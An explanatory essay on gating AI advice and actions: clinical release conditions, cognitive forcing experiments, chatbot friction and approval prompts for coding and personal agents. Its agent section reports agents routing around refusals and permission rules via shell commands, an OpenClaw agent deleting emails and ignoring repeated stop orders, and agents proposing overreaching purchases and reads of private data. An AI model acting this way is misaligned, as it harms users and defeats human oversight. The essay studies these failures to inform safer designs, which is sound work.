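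Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and usually had results one to two weeks later. They sent some abnormal-looking pictures by instant message and typically waited days for results. According to MIT Technology Review, the whole process could take up to ten weeks. The AI could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

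The AI gave a result only if the photograph was good enough. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the AI rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone without a car or paid time off.

The first premise was in doubt from the start. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that a blur or a dark patch can hide the part of the eye that matters. But clinicians differ in which pictures they consider readable, and some of the nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes. They could generally recognise an abnormal eye but often couldn't grade the severity of the disease, so their judgement was useful but couldn't fully replace the AI's.

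When the software withheld a result, the nurses retook the rejected photographs and sometimes edited them. Retaking a photograph may give a clearer view of the retina, but editing can make it pass the quality check without showing anything the camera missed, much as entering an old kidney value under today's date satisfies a rule about recent tests. The nurses could not fix the clinics' other shortages. The software had to upload each image, and one nurse complained that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

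The greatest burden came from how the clinics responded when the AI gave no result. Before the AI was introduced, a specialist would have reviewed an imperfect photograph remotely, but the trial's original rules required the patient to travel. The researchers changed the rules so that an eye specialist would first review the photograph with the patient's medical records and decide whether the trip was necessary. The AI still rejected photographs, but a rejection no longer automatically meant a trip for the patient.

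*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a related Thai study of 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for eye disease, poor sight or unreadable images. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, leaves open whether the AI judged readability more objectively than people do.

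These models are now outdated, and a newer one may cope better with a dim photograph, but capturing usable images is still difficult. MDedge reports that staff using AI eye screening in primary care at Temple University in Philadelphia had trouble doing so, and that one of those involved suggested replacing manual cameras with robotic ones to reduce user error. Eye drops that widen the pupil help, but *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) describes them as impractical for screening outside clinics. When a photograph is unreadable, some American providers repeat the examination but most refer the patient to a specialist, according to the screening company. Referral is a sensible fallback where specialists are plentiful, but in Thailand it sent more patients to the specialists whose workload the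 AI was supposed to reduce.

### Conditions met in fact and on paper

A required input can work well when it is the right one, as with oral methotrexate. Doctors prescribe the drug once a week for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, and a patient who takes it daily by mistake can die. Some cancer treatments, however, call for daily doses. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, therefore recommends that hospital software default to a weekly schedule and require a cancer indication before accepting a daily one.

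This rule holds an order, but an AI that suggests dosing schedules could use the same condition and withhold a daily schedule until the record showed a suitable cancer. The doctor nearly always knows the diagnosis and can enter it in seconds. Asking for it also helps catch a daily schedule chosen by mistake, because a doctor who meant to treat arthritis has no cancer to enter. To proceed anyway, the doctor would have to enter a false diagnosis, which the software could check against those already in the patient's record.

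Doctors can fill in a required score without learning anything from it. The Wells score estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. It is meant to help doctors decide who needs CT angiography, a scan that shows the blood vessels but exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye. Geeting and colleagues (2016) studied a hospital that made doctors assign a modified Wells score before ordering the scan. Doctors supplied the scores, but the paper's title reports that the requirement "fails to improve utilization or percentage of positive cases".

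The score's design may be one reason. A patient with more than 4 points counts as likely to have a clot. The doctor can award 3 points for judging a clot at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and a pulse above 100 adds 1.5. A doctor who already wants the scan for an anxious patient with a fast pulse can therefore reach 4.5 points without lying or checking anything else. Even a low score may not change the decision if the software still allows the order.

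An AI that withheld its advice until the doctor entered a Wells score would run the same risk. The score could be in the correct format, but the AI might then be basing its recommendation on the doctor's own guess. The release condition must bring in information that could change the recommendation, such as a new creatinine result or, for methotrexate, a cancer diagnosis.

### A driver who looks away

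Driver-assistance systems that steer and brake still need the driver to watch the road. The car uses a sensor in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver to detect signs of attention, and it sounds warnings if it finds none. In Tesla's Autopilot, a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings loses the feature for the rest of the drive, and repeated lockouts suspend it for longer.

The car steers just as well while the driver reads a text message, so the first premise needs restating here. The danger is that nobody will notice when the car steers badly. The driver can resolve this in a second by looking up, faster than any other release condition can be met.

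But the worst time to withdraw steering assistance is when the driver looks away. A doctor who gets no dose recommendation from the program can stop and think, while a driver whose car stops steering at 110 kilometres an hour may not have time to. The car therefore has to warn the driver first, then slow down safely if the driver doesn't respond. A lockout for the rest of the journey instead works as a penalty, because the driver can't end it by paying attention again. It may encourage the driver to watch the road next time.

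The sensor measures a stand-in for attention, which drivers have found ways to fake. Some hung weights on the steering wheel, as train operators had once weighted the pedal of a dead man's switch. In 2018 the American road-safety regulator ordered the maker of one such device, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. A camera is harder to get around, but it detects only where the driver's eyes are pointing, and a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

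### Showing a provisional result instead

The program could also show its dose with a flag explaining the problem and what might change the dose, such as "based on a kidney test from six months ago; a lower dose applies if creatinine clearance has fallen". This is more useful than the flag in the wildlife experiment, which showed that the model had deferred but not why. With a reason, the doctor knows what to check, although neither deferral experiment tested whether giving one makes people less likely to follow bad advice.

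Withholding a recommendation is better when the user can resolve the problem quickly, waiting does little harm, and a wrong recommendation would be persuasive and hard to check. Recommending a methotrexate schedule when the diagnosis is missing meets all three conditions. A retinal photograph that the nurse can retake while the patient is still there comes close.

Giving a provisional result is better than withholding one when nobody can resolve the problem in time and the flawed advice still improves on what the user would do without it. Suppose a rural clinic has a blurred photograph, a nurse who can't grade the disease and a six-week wait for a specialist. A provisional reading could at least help decide which patients the specialist should see first, provided the nurse understands that it can't rule the disease out.

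Software can also treat positive and negative findings differently. If half of a retinal photograph is dark and the other half shows clear signs of bleeding, the dark half is no reason to hide the bleeding, so the AI could report it as a provisional finding. But the AI could withhold a reading of "no disease", which depends on the part that nobody can see. Similarly, for the clinicians who missed necessary treatments when a score was absent, the software could display "not assessed: pneumonia still possible" in the empty space, so that nobody takes the missing score as reassurance. That wording would need testing, since clinicians still missed treatments even though the quiz covered much the same point.

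A program can also withhold only the recommendation and keep showing information that helps the user reason. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software offered eight kinds of AI-derived information, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done, as well as recommended plans. These influenced the physicians in different ways, such as helping them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. The study examined how doctors reasoned, so it can't establish that patients would do better. But it suggests that a program that can't recommend a reliable dose may still be able to show something useful, such as a graph of the patient's earlier kidney results with a gap for the missing last six months.

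Withholding some recommendations can also affect how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other received it on only some, and knew that the AI was designed that way. The researchers chose at random which decisions went without advice and kept the quality of the advice the same for both groups, so any difference between the groups came from the withholding itself.

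When the AI gave advice selectively, participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of it, while the others tended to accept less. The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort: confident participants had to weigh each recommendation against their own opinion, so the gaps gave them a rest, while less confident participants had been relying on the help. Accepting more advice was beneficial in this experiment because the advice was always appropriate. If a real program's advice is sometimes wrong, giving it selectively could lead experts to accept more errors. The experiment also involved personal finance, and participants rated their own expertise, so it is only weak evidence of how experienced doctors and trainees might respond to a dosing program that gives advice selectively.

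For the patient with the six-month-old kidney test, the choice depends on why the doctor wants the anticoagulant. If the patient has come for a routine appointment and can safely start the drug tomorrow, the program should show the old result and its date, withhold the dose and offer a button that orders a new test. The button makes ordering the test the easiest way to get the dose. If the doctor suspects a clot in the lung, the program should show a provisional first dose with its warning, order the test at the same time, and withhold its recommendation for later doses until the result arrives.

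## Asking for the user's own judgement first

Even if the kidney test is from yesterday and nothing is wrong with the program's dose, a hospital might hide that dose until the doctor has chosen one alone, waited or asked to see it. This release condition concerns the doctor's reasoning rather than the patient's record, so the doctor can meet it without ordering a test or phoning anyone. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that require thought, delay or a first judgement before AI advice appears or before the user may accept it. Medicine used the same idea before AI advice, in checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative.

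The usual reason for hiding good advice at first is anchoring. People start from the first answer they have and adjust it too little as other evidence comes in. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models several ways of consulting an AI and applies an anchoring effect only where the person sees the recommendation before making a judgement. A doctor who works out a dose from the chart before seeing the program's dose has a separate figure, rather than just a check on the program's, and has a reason to look again if the two differ.

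AI suggestions influence experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, the final estimates depended on both the expert's independent estimate (a weight of 0.57) and the AI's suggestion (0.41). Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The estimates moved towards the AI's suggestion whether that made them better or worse.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the experiment that most later work cites. For *To Trust or to Think*, they recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 199. They excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper does not report. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate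 replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. It was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that had few. An attentive participant could notice the mistake from the photograph.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The remaining three designs held the same suggestion and explanation back:

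- **On request:** the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Decide first:** the participant made both choices, then saw the advice and could revise them.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The table gives results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove. The figures for questions the AI got right are calculated from the published averages and the fact that it got a quarter of the questions wrong.

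| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct, when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, holding the advice back reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient. They still did much worse than people who never saw the AI, 49% of whom got these questions right. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, but the fall in people following the AI (from 30% to 26%) was not statistically significant.

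Overall accuracy did not improve. The calculated row suggests that people did about five points worse on the questions where the AI was right. That gap could be chance, but those questions made up three quarters of the total, so even a small loss on them could cancel the gain on the other quarter.

The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that making a first decision works better than waiting 30 seconds. People who waited may have used the time to form their own answer.

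Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). With these designs, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less willing to use the system again, but neither difference was significant. People who trusted and liked the system least tended to do best when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. On questions the AI got wrong, correct complete decisions rose from 2% to 11% among those above the median and from 3% to 6% among those below it, and the smaller rise was not significant. The researchers worry that forcing mainly helps people who already do better at such tasks. But the two groups gained almost equally on the first choice, 21 points and 17, so the evidence of an unequal benefit is fairly weak. The people who enjoyed mental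 effort more were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

### What later studies found

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a later experiment, with a sample of 373, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the pattern that Buçinca and colleagues described. Judging whether a patient will become violent is also much harder than finding the rice in a photograph, and making people re-examine a case can't help much if doing so doesn't reveal the AI's mistake.

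*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A hospital could therefore try making the dose easier to check, for instance by showing the creatinine value and the formula beside it, before requiring doctors to work out every dose themselves.

None of the three designs in the meal experiment required users to consider explicitly why an AI suggestion might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment that way. The same paper warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

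*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the order of human and AI judgement. It compares ways of combining clinicians with an AI in four diagnostic tasks, using past cases and online questionnaires. The participants were 14 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessing short endoscopy videos.

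| Accuracy | Clinician alone | AI alone | AI's answer first | Clinician's answer first | Second clinician settles disagreements (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| ECG | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy | 77% | 82% | not tested | 80% | 85% |

In the last column, the AI's answer stands if it matches the first clinician's. If it doesn't, a second clinician decides without seeing either answer. The researchers simulated this process, which nobody used in the studies, by drawing clinicians at random from the recorded answers.

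No single arrangement was best for every task, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that a hospital should test the options in its own setting. But only the MRI and ECG studies tried both orders, and clinicians in both did better when they saw the AI's answer first, by 7 percentage points in the MRI study and 16 in the ECG study. The X-ray and endoscopy results can't show which order is better, because every clinician in those studies answered before seeing the AI's answer.

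This doesn't refute anchoring, because the MRI software was right more often than the radiologists, so a pull towards its answers would have improved their accuracy on average. Anchoring does harm when the software's answer is worse than the one the person would have reached alone, and a hospital can't know how often that happens without measuring both.

The ECG gap may partly reflect chance differences between the groups. The researchers assigned the 44 participants at random, but they recorded unaided performance only for those who answered first. The others may have been better at reading ECGs. In the MRI study, the same radiologists worked in both orders, so its smaller gap is more trustworthy.

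### Friction in chatbots

A chatbot can write an entire answer from a one-line request, which leaves the user little to do. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six interfaces that make each exchange harder. Twenty-four people wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each of the six, with an ordinary chatbot, and with no chatbot. They rated how strongly they felt the text was their own on a five-point scale, averaging 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.71 when writing alone.

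| Interface | What it demands | Ownership rating |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot only asks questions, so the user has to write the answer | 4.25 |
| Think Multiplier | The user writes a prompt of at least 20 words and gets a reply about half as long | 3.92 |
| Less is More | The user gets one sentence at a time | 3.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The user moves a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 3.21 |
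| User Echo | The user drafts a tentative answer before the chatbot replies | 3.04 |
| Hold Reveal | The user holds down four keys at once to see the reply | 3.00 |

All six interfaces also increased workload and time. On this short task, participants took longer on average with each of them than when they wrote the paragraph without AI.

User Echo, the interface closest to the decide-first design, caused the smallest rise in frustration. But it was also the only one that did not significantly improve participants' later recall of what they had written, compared with the ordinary chatbot. Chen and Gero suggest that after contributing an idea, people could still get finished prose from the chatbot, which they adopted without much further thought. Elenchus never supplied an answer to adopt, and it improved recall the most. However, one participant who had already settled on an argument and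 wanted supporting material found its questions frustrating.

The paragraphs had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether any of these interfaces stops people from accepting mistakes. It measured effort, memory and the feeling of authorship, which matter more to a student than to a doctor choosing a dose.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes a stricter version for teaching programming, an interface called Lead-and-Reveal. The AI writes a program, which stays hidden at first. At each step, the learner answers a question about what the code should do next, with up to three retries. A correct answer reveals the matching line of code and an explanation of how it contributes to the solution. The learner can use the program only when every line is visible. User Echo, by contrast, asks for one draft and then releases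 everything.

### When the first answer is wrong

A doctor who has committed to a dose may defend it when the AI recommends a different one. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that users who have to predict first become anchored in their own prediction when they interpret the AI's output. If so, forcing users to predict first would replace anchoring on the AI's output with anchoring on their own prediction.

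There is some evidence for this. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 330 clinicians in the same four kinds of task, apparently the same people that Cabitza and colleagues studied. The paper compared the odds that a clinician kept a wrong first answer against correct advice with the odds of switching to the correct advice. The ratio for MRI was 6.94, where 1 would mean that the two were equally likely. The radiologists' accuracy fits this pattern. It was 76% before they saw the AI and 77% afterwards, when copying the AI would have given 80%.

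The X-ray ratio was only 0.20. Those orthopaedists also answered first, but they generally switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and their accuracy rose from 79% to 88%. Answering first therefore doesn't always make people stick to a wrong answer. The MRI radiologists may have distrusted the software regardless of the order, although they did better when its answer came first.

Asking clinicians how sure they are may help show where the problem lies. Among MRI readers with low initial confidence who saw advice without an explanation, every change of mind was an improvement. With an explanation, more of their changes were for the worse. So the program could accept an unsure first answer as it stands, and ask for a second look when a confident clinician and the AI disagree.

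Another remedy is to give the disagreement to somebody who has nothing to defend, as in the simulated arrangement. Suppose clinicians are right with probability *H*, the AI with probability *A*, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first clinician and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second clinician agrees with that one:

accuracy = *HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

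For MRI, with *H* = 0.76 and *A* = 0.80, this gives 0.61 + 0.15 + 0.12, or about 87%, the same as the simulation. The second radiologist would have to read about 32 of every 100 scans. For the ECGs, where clinicians alone were right only 54% of the time, the second opinion was too inaccurate to help, and showing people the AI's answer worked much better.

### When the AI is usually right

Forcing users to judge first takes extra time on every case and can only prevent errors on the few where the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, holding the advice back raised accuracy on the first choice by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. As a rough estimate from those figures, it increases overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong one time in twenty, it would lower accuracy by nearly four points.

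That calculation weights all errors equally. If accepting a wrong dose did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, forcing users to give their own judgement first would be worthwhile even with the better AI. For most routine recommendations, though, the objection seems to me a sound argument against forcing them to do so every time.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking the AI's uncertainty into account. A 30-second wait on each of 100 recommendations adds 50 minutes, while a wait on only the ten least certain adds five minutes. Choosing cases by the AI's uncertainty still misses those where the AI is confident and wrong. *When is using AI the rational choice?* includes another option, in which people solve the problem first and consult the AI only if they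 are not confident. A doctor who is confident about a dose then spends no time on the AI, but if the dose is wrong, the doctor never sees the AI's figure, which might have corrected it.

Holmberg and colleagues accept that a high level of automation may suit low-stakes or time-critical work. However, the pathology experts leaned more on the AI under time pressure, so a hospital that drops the first-judgement rule in an emergency does so when anchoring is probably strongest. That may still be the right choice if the AI is good and the patient can't wait.

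### Token answers

A doctor who must enter a dose before seeing the program's can type the standard dose for every patient, and the software will record a first judgement that the doctor never made. Similarly, a doctor can release a held order by clicking out of reflex. The request button is even easier to press without thinking.

While developing Think Multiplier, Chen and Gero found that people could easily get around a word minimum, so they added a check that rejected repeated sentences. One participant still padded ordinary requests with long strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A third described "writing things for the sake of writing things". Lead-and-Reveal has a similar weakness, since a learner with three retries can sometimes guess the next step.

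People cooperated more with User Echo, often writing a real position before the chatbot replied. Perhaps this was because the chatbot built on what they wrote, so a thoughtful draft got a better reply. The best way to prevent token answers is probably to ask for something the user has a reason to get right. A hospital could keep the doctor's first choice of dose in the record beside the final one, where the pharmacist would see both. The trial of written reasons for prescribing antibiotics suggests that clinicians take more care over an answer that colleagues will read.

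Researchers can also test for token answers by comparing first answers with those of similar people who get no AI help. If the first answers are clearly worse, people are saving their effort for the second attempt. Cabitza and colleagues used first answers in their studies to measure what clinicians could do alone. Careless first answers would make the clinicians look less capable, and the AI more helpful, than they were.

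### Two kinds of error

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance and underreliance as opposite failures, as earlier automation research did. A single accuracy figure combines them. Suppose a program recommends the right dose for 80 of 100 patients, and doctors who reject a wrong dose always find the right one.

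| | Advice shown at once | Doctor decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Right advice rejected | 3 of 80 (4%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| Patients who get the right dose | 85 | 85 |

A study that reported only accuracy would find no difference between these designs, while one that reported only overreliance would strongly favour deciding first and miss the eight extra patients whose doctors rejected a correct dose. Studies of cognitive forcing therefore need to report separately the share of wrong advice that people accept and the share of right advice that they reject. They also need a group without AI, because a doctor who accepts a wrong dose might have chosen it without the advice.

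## Approval prompts before an AI agent acts

An approval prompt holds back an AI agent until a person allows its next step. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. An approval prompt is only a required acknowledgement on the scale of force applied earlier to the kidney order, because one click releases the action.

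### One tool call from proposal to result

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "send this email", and a separate program called the harness carries it out. The harness is the natural place to block an action, because nothing happens on the user's computer until the harness runs the call.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clear old log files out of a project, and the model proposes a command that deletes a folder.

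1. The model writes the tool call and stops.
2. The harness compares the call with its deny rules. If one matches, it refuses the call.
3. If no deny rule matches, the harness looks for "allow" and "ask" rules. If it finds only an allow rule, it runs the call without a prompt.
4. In every other case, it shows the user the command and waits.
5. If the user approves, the harness runs the command and gives the model the output. If the user refuses, the model gets a message to that effect and writes its next call.

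*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes much the same order as a general pattern for agents: deny rules, allow rules, then a person. Checking the deny rules first prevents a careless allow rule from permitting something the user has forbidden.

In the last step, which has no close parallel in the hospital examples, the model carries on with the task after a refusal and usually tries something else. This is useful if the new approach is harmless, but the model may also find another way to do what the user refused. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the programmer felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish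 between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Agents can get around written rules in the same way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for running an agent without approval prompts.) In 77 of the reports, the harness had rules that covered its own file-reading and file-editing tools but not commands the agent ran in the computer's shell, so an agent that was refused a file through those tools could open it with a shell command.

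Many harnesses check shell commands, but they match a command's text rather than its effect. A rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not catch a short Python program that deletes the same files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

### Telling an agent to ask

Those checks all happen outside the model. A user can also write "ask me first" in the instructions, and when the model follows that instruction, the result looks the same.

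In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more. She said the instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent started deleting emails.

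A screenshot from Yue, Meta's safety director, shows her trying to stop her OpenClaw agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 she told it to stop, repeating the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

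The Meta AI director's instruction was text in the model's working memory, and no other software checked whether she had approved anything. Her orders to stop were also only text, and she had to shut down the programs on the computer to stop the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise had no more force than the original instruction.

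If the harness had held every delete call until Yue clicked a button to approve it, losing the instruction would have done little harm. Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. In 38, the model ignored an instruction it still had, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its working memory (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that had dropped out of its working memory.

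Many products let users keep standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because the model that might go wrong is also the one interpreting the file. Guidance that developers write for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, has a similar limit. Training on such a document can make a model more likely to pause before destroying something, which helps because no list of rules covers every case. But the training affects only what the model proposes, and the harness still runs any action its own rules allow.

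Even a check that the agent can't skip can make mistakes, especially if it relies on a model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by what they can do. In a test on ordinary tools, a rule of "never" failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those outside it. Referring uncertain cases to a person lowered the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%.

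### Single calls, whole plans and sandboxes

Approving each action gives the user the most control but also the most work. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Wang and colleagues say that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. Each prompt also shows only part of the work, so the user may see a deletion without knowing its purpose.

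People seem to engage more with a prompt that covers a whole plan, which shows the purpose and requires one decision, than with prompts for single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Inattention can't explain the whole difference, since users may disagree with how a plan would do the job, while most single commands are harmless and deserve approval.

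A plan can't list every call an agent will make. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Anyone might approve "clean up old branches" as a line in a plan, and if that approval covers every later call, nobody reviews the deletion before it runs. A compromise is to ask for approval at a few points during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, when an early error may already have spoiled everything after it.

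A sandbox limits which files and connections the agent's commands can reach. The agent works freely inside it, and the user gets a prompt only when a command needs something outside, which removes many prompts. The operating system enforces the limit whatever the command looks like. But Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit. In some, it blocked legitimate work, such as running a program's tests. The harness then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users turned the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so the agent can still delete the project it is working on.

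Zhong and colleagues propose letting the calls run and holding back their results. Their system, YoloFS, records an agent's changes separately and applies them to the real files only after the user has reviewed and accepted them. It still asks before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent thought the damage was part of the job, but the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions.

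This lets the user decide once the effects are visible, but the user still has to find the bad change in the list. The approach also protects only files, so it can't undo an email the agent has sent or a bill it has paid.

### A simulated day with an overreaching agent

Yan tested whether settling permissions in advance protects people better. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, and its tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private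 messages.

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and sent only the doubtful ones to the participant. Yan had run this model before the study, so everyone in the group saw the same ten prompts, three for required actions and seven for all the overreach actions.

The third group wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

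| | Approval of every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Overreach prompts that the participant approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Total time on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

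The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the extra blocking didn't come from people refusing everything.

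The model in the second group referred all seven overreach actions to the participants. The 53.9% therefore shows how people answered when given ten prompts instead of eighteen, not how well a model can stop overreach.

The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who explicitly approved 133 of them, or two thirds. Those 133 made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

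Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Keeping the decision open was reasonable, since they couldn't know what the agent would propose. But in 56 cases, an "ask" rule triggered a prompt about an action that the participant had said before the task the assistant should never take. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

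It's unclear why people who had written rules approved more. "Never" rules account for part of the gap in approval rates, because they removed some actions that participants would probably have denied. But the 39.6% counts those actions as blocked and is still 20 points below the figure for people asked to approve every action. Seeing fewer prompts can't explain the gap either, because the model-review group also saw about ten and approved 46% of the overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already been careful, but the designs differed in too many ways to tell from Yan's data. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high control, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

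Approving an overreach prompt was not necessarily a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by the task rather than by what participants wanted. Many travellers would welcome the call to the airport, for example, and between 84% and 100% of each group approved it. Without that call, the approval rates for overreach prompts fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. Reading private messages is harder to justify as helpful, yet participants who had written rules approved it 74% of the time.

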